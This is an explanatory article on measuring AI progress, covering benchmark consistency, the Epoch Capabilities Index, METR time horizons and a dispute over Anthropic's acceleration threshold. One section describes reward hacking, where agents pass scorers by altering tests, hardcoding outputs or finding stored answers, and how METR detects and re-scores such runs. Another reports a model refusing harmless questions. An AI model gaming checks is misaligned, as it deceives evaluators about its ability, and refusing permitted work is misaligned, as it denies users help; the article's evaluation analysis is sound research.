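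METR found a similar mixture on longer tasks. On software tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate of about half would be a poor prediction for most individual tasks.

Humanity's First Exam compares people and models only on single tries. Four people answered one question from each set with pen and paper and got 90.8% right. The best models were more accurate on a single try than a typical participant. Nobody measured how consistent people were, which would be difficult because they would remember their earlier answers. Comparing the models' 86% with an assumed 100% for people would be an example of the bias Buckner describes.

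The selection of questions affects both the human and the model results. The researchers kept a set only if at least three of the four people had solved its original question, so the human score could not fall below 75%. The questions also target weaknesses of earlier models, so the 18 models are probably more consistent on ordinary easy questions. However, 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had written the test.

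The results also depend on test-time compute. The table shows the share of sets in which each model got all 16 answers right at its low and highest reasoning settings. The average number of tokens (pieces of text) it used for reasoning is in brackets.

| Model | Low setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% (14) | 92.4% (204) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% (65) | 83.4% (382) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% (787) | 85.8% (9,852) |
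| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% (32) | 67.6% (6,340) |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first of the four models at the highest setting but third at the low one. But the settings are not equivalent across models. Gemini 4 Neon wrote more tokens at "low" than GPT-6.2 Astra did at its highest setting, though this comparison is rough because companies count tokens differently.

Some failures had little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions on 1.6% of its tries. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures because models shouldn't refuse such simple tasks. That is sensible for judging how useful a model is, but less so for judging whether it can do a task such as counting mugs.

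### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

Automatic scorers check for a sign of success, such as a program passing a set of tests or a file containing the right number. An agent that can run commands may produce that sign without doing the task, for example by changing the tests, writing the expected outputs into its program, or finding a stored copy of the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. The score then shows that the agent found a weakness in the test, which may take considerable skill, but not that it can do the task. Buckner points out that people do this too. The players who abandoned hard ARC-AGI-3 games to earn more from easy ones may be an example.

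METR runs each task six times and looks for suspicious runs before it publishes a result. Language models and keyword searches flag some of these runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. They also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish, because otherwise its score would understate its ability.

How evaluators re-score runs that involved reward hacking can matter as much as detecting them. Suppose an agent passes four of six runs, two of them by reward hacking. Its raw success rate is 67%, which falls to 33% if evaluators count those two runs as failures and to 50% if they discard them. Counting them as failures measures how often the agent actually did the task. Discarding them assumes that, without hacking, the agent would have done as well on those runs as on the others, which nobody has observed.

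An agent can also improve its score without cheating if the test is too easy. Srivastava and colleagues had models write their own tests while building business agents, and 65% of the builds reached a near-perfect score on them, often within two or three rounds. Over the course of a build, the agents made by Claude Opus 4.8 gained an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests, but 3.2 points on cases the model had not seen.

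## Joining old and new benchmarks on one scale

Even a fair benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best systems of 2026 would get nearly everything right on an older test such as WinoGrande. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is too hard to compare early models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was much more capable. No single test covers the whole period, so researchers who want a long-run trend have to link several.

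Schools have a similar problem tracking pupils' progress from year to year, since a test for seven-year-olds is no use for sixteen-year-olds. Psychologists use a method called vertical scaling to link tests for different ages. It has a poor reputation because different versions of the method can lead to different conclusions about whether pupils' progress speeds up or slows down as they get older.

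### How shared systems link two tests

The links come from systems that took more than one test. Ho and colleagues use a formula that relates a system's score on a benchmark to its capability:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and it is steeper when the questions are more similar in difficulty.

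| Capability minus difficulty | Score with slope 1 | Score with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 73% | 88% |
| +2 | 88% | 98% |

This is a form of item response theory that adds a slope to the simplest version. Psychologists usually apply the theory to single questions marked right or wrong, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question and use the percentage score as the answer.

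The formula also works in reverse:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

On a benchmark with slope 1, a system that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a system that scores 27% is 1 unit below it. The two systems are about 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Suppose that system X scores 50% on an old test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and system Y scores 88%. This places X at 0 and Y at 2 on the scale. Y also scores 12% on a new, harder test, on which a later system, Z, scores 50%. If the new test has a slope of 1, Y's score implies that the test's difficulty is 4, so Z is four units above X even though X and Z have no test in common. But if the slope is 2, the difficulty is 3, and Z is only three units above X.

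Y's scores fit both possibilities, so researchers need scores from another system that took both tests. Suppose that system scored 95% on the old test, which puts its capability at 3. A score of 27% on the new test would mean the new test has a slope of 1, and a score of 50% would mean a slope of 2. With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores are closest overall to the observed ones.

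Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, a model with a capability of 1 has a predicted WinoGrande score of 73%, and GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, has a predicted score of 93%.

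### Results on the joined scale

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used the same set-up for every model, and others came from outside sources, where the set-up often varied between models.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's rise is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09, and GPT-5. The formula contains no release dates, so the researchers did not build this steady rise into it.

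METR's time horizons offer a more concrete check on the scale. They express a model's ability as how long the tasks it can complete take humans. Capability on the joined scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Single benchmarks usually did worse. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 with enough data, and GPQA Diamond's was 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. On the fitted line, a gain of 0.55 units, about a year's progress, multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

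This agreement shows that the scale isn't arbitrary, but the R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it might seem, because newer models are better at almost everything.

The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues call this assumption clearly false but useful. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, Claude models did better than the formula predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Two models with the same capability on this scale can be good at different things.

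### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value follows from those two. On the earlier scale these models were 0.84 units apart, so one old unit equals about 24 points, and the trend of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year.

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change slightly even if nobody has retested it. The values have no meaning on their own, but they can be converted back into benchmark scores. GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting, for example, has a value of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

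In data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index with a score of 162.5 (90% confidence interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, well inside that interval, so the index could not show which model was more capable. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning.

Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The September trend line had predicted about 168 for November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the expected range. About one record-setting model in twenty should score that high even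 if the pace of progress hasn't changed, so this result alone is modest evidence of further acceleration.

### Benchmarks that change along with the models

The rise from 6 to 14 points a year is the index's most important finding about the shift to reasoning models, but it is disputed. Critics point out that people write benchmarks to separate the models of their own time, so few people make or run a test on which every current model scores 2% or 98%. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, developers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, all things these models did well. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the new tests.

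Wrongly estimated slopes could make steady progress appear to speed up. Suppose that capability rises by one unit a year. On old tests with a slope of 1, a model that starts at 50% reaches 73% a year later. On new tests with a slope of 2, it reaches 88%, a gain of 2 in log-odds. Dividing that gain by the correct slope gives one unit of progress. But if the fitting procedure estimates the slope at 1.5, the result is 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 units, and progress appears to have sped up by a third.

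The procedure could plausibly make such a mistake. Its estimate of a new benchmark's slope depends on the scores of older models that were also tested on it. Many of those scores are close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat, so they provide little information about the slope. Ho and colleagues think their scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The formula also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched, and nobody has shown that real benchmarks fit this assumption closely.

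The fit also includes a penalty on large values, which can make steep slopes look shallower. By one estimate, benchmarks from 2024 onwards in the index's data are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty. The example above uses these slopes, although the figure without the penalty is not necessarily the true one.

Slope errors would have to be larger than this to account for the whole acceleration. A steady 6 points a year would appear as 14 only if the procedure estimated the new slopes at less than half their true values.

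A change in what the tests cover could have a similar effect without any error in the slopes. Suppose models steadily gain two units a year in reasoning and one unit a year in general knowledge. If reasoning makes up a quarter of the index and general knowledge the rest, the index rises by 1.25 units a year. If new tests increase reasoning's share to three quarters, the index rises by 1.75 units a year, or 40% faster. Each score would be accurate, but the index would have gradually shifted from measuring mostly general knowledge to measuring mostly reasoning.

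Neither effect can explain a large gain on one unchanged test. On the same qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored about eight times as high as GPT-4o. Reasoning models were much better at competition mathematics, so the dispute is about whether progress in general capability sped up as much as the index suggests.

### Epoch AI's checks on the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the acceleration in four measures: the index itself, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that rises to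 infinity at a fixed date.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best across the measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate.

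A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. The study also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

Companies release models more often than they used to, which can make progress look faster if each release counts equally. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with daily values and with only the main releases of three large developers, and reached the same broad conclusions. The acceleration also appears in the mathematics index, which used results on individual questions, with a separate slope estimated for each, instead of combining whole benchmarks.

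Three measures showed acceleration, but all three could be affected by a change in scale where old and new tests are joined. Of the named tests in the mathematics index, only MATH Level 5 is older than 2024. METR's tasks include a set of very short software tasks and a set of longer ones, and critics note that progress appears to speed up at about the point where the best models had mastered the short set. WeirdML is a single benchmark with no such join, and it showed no acceleration. The critics would expect this, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that training had focused on other things.

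Epoch AI cautions that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can easily check the answers. The evidence for a real acceleration is therefore fairly good in those two fields and weak elsewhere. A better test would give old and new models the same questions, from very easy to very hard, on a wide range of subjects.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

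In the autumn of 2026, a disputed slope of this kind became important for Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Applying the threshold requires dividing the recent slope by the earlier one.

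METR made the comparison in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link this version to the public index, so values on the two are not directly comparable.

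METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends considerably on how one does the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

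METR offered two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR concluded that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

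Changing the set of tests could bias the ratio in either direction. The earlier period includes the arrival of reasoning models, so if the new tests overstated progress in that period, the earlier slope is too steep and the true ratio is higher than 1.9. If Anthropic added tests after October 2025 that separated its newest models especially well, the true ratio may be lower. Outsiders can't check this, because most of the tests are internal and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

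The shape of the trend is also open to question. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, redraws METR's chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. The remaining data also fit a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The two fits give similar short-term forecasts but diverge over time. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, a model gains 28.5 points in the first year, and a 4-point jump followed by the 1.63 rate gives almost the same result. After three years, the forecasts differ by about eight points, which is more than six months of progress at the old rate.

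Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. Shortly before, the company had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's estimates include values above and below 2, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Even a clear result would cover only half of the rule, because an index measures how fast capability is rising, not why. Based on its wider investigation, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that figure substantially uncertain.

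### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, might seem to avoid these problems. It has a natural unit and a true zero, never saturates, and needs no new questions. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips a company uses.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence that training compute is a poor substitute for measured capability. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods had contributed more than extra compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of that number had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) describes a clarification that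 the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

Compute doesn't track capability over time because developers learn to do more with the same amount. Ho and colleagues used their joined scale to estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 36 times as many in 2024.

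The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. But they used only 10¹⁹ operations to train their largest models and studied only the first stage of training, so their result probably leaves out much of what large developers have learned. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, new models would soon be more capable than older ones trained with the same compute.

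Kaplan also discussed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers calculate it after the first stage of training, before they use trial and reward to teach the model to reason and follow instructions. Lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using limits based partly on loss to decide when developers should pause until they understand their models better. Kaplan replied that loss misses everything a model gains from the later training, and compared the losses of several models with their values on Anthropic's version of the index:

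| Model | Pretraining loss | Value on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest index value. The index may favour reasoning models, but its choice of tests is unlikely to explain the whole 22-point gap.

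Loss does have one advantage in the dispute about acceleration, because a developer can measure every model on the same text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same private material from the company's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast, and a change of test can't explain the difference.

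The sevenfold change can't be compared directly with METR's 1.9, because it concerns a different company and a different scale, and nobody knows how many index points correspond to a given fall in loss. OpenAI's loss trend shows no change of pace in 2024, but it wouldn't show one even if capabilities had accelerated sharply, because most of the gains in reasoning models came from training done after the loss was measured.

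## Human working time as a unit of difficulty

METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people need to do it. This unit is more familiar than an index value of 150 or a pretraining loss of 0.9, neither of which shows what work a model can do. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of success on tasks that take skilled people two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, so the model may finish such a task in minutes.

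### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts by timing professionals it hires from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average, and METR asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A typical task has about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times).

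Suppose four people try a task. One gives up, and the others finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes. The human time for the task is

(40 × 60 × 90)^(1/3) = 60 minutes

The ordinary average is 63 minutes, so the choice between it and the geometric mean hardly matters here. If the slowest person had taken 15 hours, the ordinary average would be 333 minutes and the geometric mean 129 minutes, because the geometric mean gives much less weight to one very slow person.

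METR then runs an AI agent several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, with less weight on tasks that have many close relatives in the set. One way to write the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

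Suppose an agent succeeds on 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. These rates are equally far from 50%, so the curve crosses 50% halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes. The agent has a two-hour horizon, and the slope works out at 0.6:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
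| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

In a research note, METR (2026) derives horizons for other success rates from the same curve. This agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The two horizons are linked because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) explains in a note on limitations. If new successes on long tasks raised this agent's 50% horizon to three hours but flattened the slope to 0.45, its 80% horizon would fall to about 21 minutes, even if it did no worse on short tasks.

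### Why the unit seems to survive new methods

This calculation doesn't depend on how the agent works. The time people need for a task is the same whether a text predictor, a reasoning model or an agent with tools attempts it, so METR can put GPT-2 and the agents of 2026 on one chart. Epoch AI's index uses only AI systems' scores, so it has no such outside reference. Nguyen and Fithian call METR's approach "capability anchoring" and mention an older example from schools, the Lexile Framework, which ties reading ability to the difficulty of texts.

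Human working time is a useful unit of difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, and researchers have to check this for each kind of system and task. Nguyen and Fithian's results are somewhat reassuring about systems. When they predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, a curve with one slope for all 26 AI systems did better than a separate slope for each system on 11 of 12 measures. If newer methods had greatly changed the link between human time and AI success, separate slopes should have done better.

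The evidence is more mixed on whether human time predicts AI success across different kinds of task. METR treats a time horizon as meaningless for a set of tasks if more than half the models have a slope below 0.25. At that slope, tasks would have to become about 800 times longer for success to fall from 77% to 23%, compared with 16 times in the example above. Nguyen and Fithian call human time a strong predictor of AI success on METR's software tasks, but they cite studies that found it a weak predictor for video understanding and for a broad range of paid work.

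Time horizons also depend on whose completion times are used. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to problems from a mathematical programming website and cautions that the results depend on the human baseline and the family of problems. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. It thinks their times are probably longer than an expert already familiar with the work would need.

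### From March 2025 to the 16-hour limit

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were new tasks that take people seconds, and the rest were longer tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every seven months.

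In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original set with 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on five of the 31, compared with six of the original 14, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

The new tasks changed the trend for recent models:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
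|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row shows no change partly because METR kept its original estimates for the oldest models. The later rows changed because estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer ones rose. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones, although neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but anyone who quotes such a multiple should say which version of the estimates it comes from.

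Version 1.1 is not an independent check on the original trend, because the two versions have 155 tasks in common, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes. The trend is also a weak guide to future progress. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

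Models soon outgrew the new tasks too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the set had few very long tasks and the times for many of those were guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

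The intervals are so wide because METR has to extend the curve beyond most of its tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 85% of eight-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 59 hours, but if it succeeded on 90%, its horizon would be 101 hours. With only 31 long tasks, five percentage points is one or two tasks, and a few lucky runs or a faulty scorer could produce that difference.

The shape of the curve also matters more at these lengths. The Project Euler paper tried a second curve, on which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if an agent had a constant risk of failing in each minute of work. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons. But for an agent with a two-hour horizon, the exponential curve predicts 6% success on eight-hour tasks, while METR's predicts 23%.

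### The November 2026 update

In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR needed harder tasks for the update, so it added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. The long end of the scale therefore depends on judgments of how long people would need.

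*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, such as GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

Models did worse when tasks needed judgment, as in designing new tests for AI systems or scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These are only two kinds of task, and only METR's staff judged the first, but the results still show that tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a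 model.

Part of the difference probably comes from training, which is easier on work that a computer can check. A task of that kind may therefore be easier for a model than one that needs judgment, even if both take a person an hour.

Horizons on everyday work also appear to be much shorter than the chart suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and part from comparing METR's self-contained tasks with messier work that requires knowledge of a company's projects. METR had found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons for different kinds of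 paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam's comparison is good evidence against applying a horizon from METR's tasks to office work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were exact, although it may come from only two or three people. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed were all faster, or all slower, than typical professionals by about as much as one person differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be 5 hours or 28.

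This kind of error multiplies every human time by the same number, so it doesn't change the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up or down but keeps its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date on which models reach a given horizon by about four months. That matters little for a long-run trend, but more to a company deciding whether to give an agent a day's work.

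Leaving out failed attempts also biases the times downward. Suppose two people finish a task in 60 and 90 minutes and a third gives up after three hours. METR's method gives 73 minutes. Counting the third attempt as three hours raises the figure to 99 minutes, which is probably still too low because that person would have needed longer to finish. In the re-analysis, accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

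METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could make its estimate of the doubling time too long. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this. If those people worked twice as fast as the people who did the short tasks, the long tasks would take the short-task group twice as long as METR recorded. The rise from a 4-minute horizon to a 16-hour one, which is about eight doublings on METR's scale, would then be about nine, and the true doubling time would be about 11% shorter.

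### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which may not be true even if the times are accurate. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the AI systems' results, then fitting a flexible curve that related difficulty to human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Growth in a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

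A flexible curve can fit noise in the data, so the researchers tested theirs by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Their curves scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the different methods gave nearly the same results.

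Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of each system's ability on the tasks. After rescaling, the two were almost identical (R² of 0.996), and the match was closer than the one between METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's own. METR's straight line passes through the flat stretch, so for systems in that range it measures overall ability well but gives a poor estimate of how long a task they can do. The finding therefore doesn't challenge the exponential trend, but it casts doubt on the minutes assigned to particular models.

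### Whether the exponential comes from people

Critics of the chart have another explanation for the exponential growth. The time people need may itself grow exponentially with the difficulty of a task. Suppose each extra unit of difficulty doubles human time, and a model's ability rises by one unit every four months:

| Months | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

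The model improves steadily, while its horizon grows exponentially because of how people slow down on harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison is consistent with this, since the ability estimates matched the logarithm of the horizon, not the horizon itself. It would also be strange to treat hours as a direct measure of capability, because Claude Opus 4.6's gain of about seven hours over Opus 4.5 would then count as more progress than all earlier AI systems together had made since the field began.

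The argument weakens the inference from exponential growth in horizons to exponential improvement in AI. Twice the horizon could mean twice the capability only if capability has a unit. But if horizons keep doubling, models will still be able to do longer pieces of human work, whichever explanation of the growth is right.

METR's trend may also be distorted because it combines short and long tasks that differ in more than length. The 66 short tasks take a person seconds, while the longer ones require an agent to work through many steps. A doubling of human time may therefore add more difficulty in one set than in the other. Suppose each doubling requires one unit of extra ability among the short tasks and half a unit among the long ones. A series of models that gains two units a year would double its time horizon twice a year until it had mastered the short tasks, and four times a year after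 that. The chart would show a sudden acceleration even though the models had improved at a constant rate.

The disputed acceleration of 2024 came at about this point. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, just above the short tasks, also suggests that difficulty is unevenly spaced there. But the join can't explain growth well above it, such as the rise from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to a working week for GPT-6 Astra. It mainly casts doubt on comparisons between the recent growth rate and the rate before 2024.

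### Tasks that no person has finished

Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 of METR's scale had no valid measured human time, usually because METR could not obtain timings or too few people succeeded. These tasks instead use an expert's estimate of how long people would take. The estimate may be good when the expert has often done similar work, but nobody has tested it on the task itself.

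Timing people on longer tasks soon becomes impractical. Four attempts at a 40-hour task cost $16,000 at $100 an hour, and some will fail. A year-long task takes a year to time, and horizons would grow tenfold in that time at the recent rate. Nguyen and Fithian add that human time may stop tracking AI difficulty in a simple way beyond the tasks tested so far. The curve could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and a straight line fitted to the data would not show this.

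Longer projects are also harder to treat as single tasks. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that people can't trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most year-long projects involve several people, and their total hours depend on how they divide the work. If one engineer needs 12 months for a project and a team of six needs three months, the project takes 12 or 18 months of human working time, depending on who does it.

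METR's method cannot assign a human time to a task that no human has completed, because it averages the times of successful attempts. Mathematicians may work for decades on a problem without solving it, and those decades show only that a solution takes longer than anyone has yet spent. If an AI system solved such a problem, testers could record the success but could not plot it on the time axis.

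## Whether capability has a unit

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons cover many of the same models, but since late 2024 the index has risen by roughly the same number of points each year, while time horizons have grown by more minutes each year than the year before. Whether progress is steady or accelerating depends on whether capability grows in proportion to points, to minutes or to neither.

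### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

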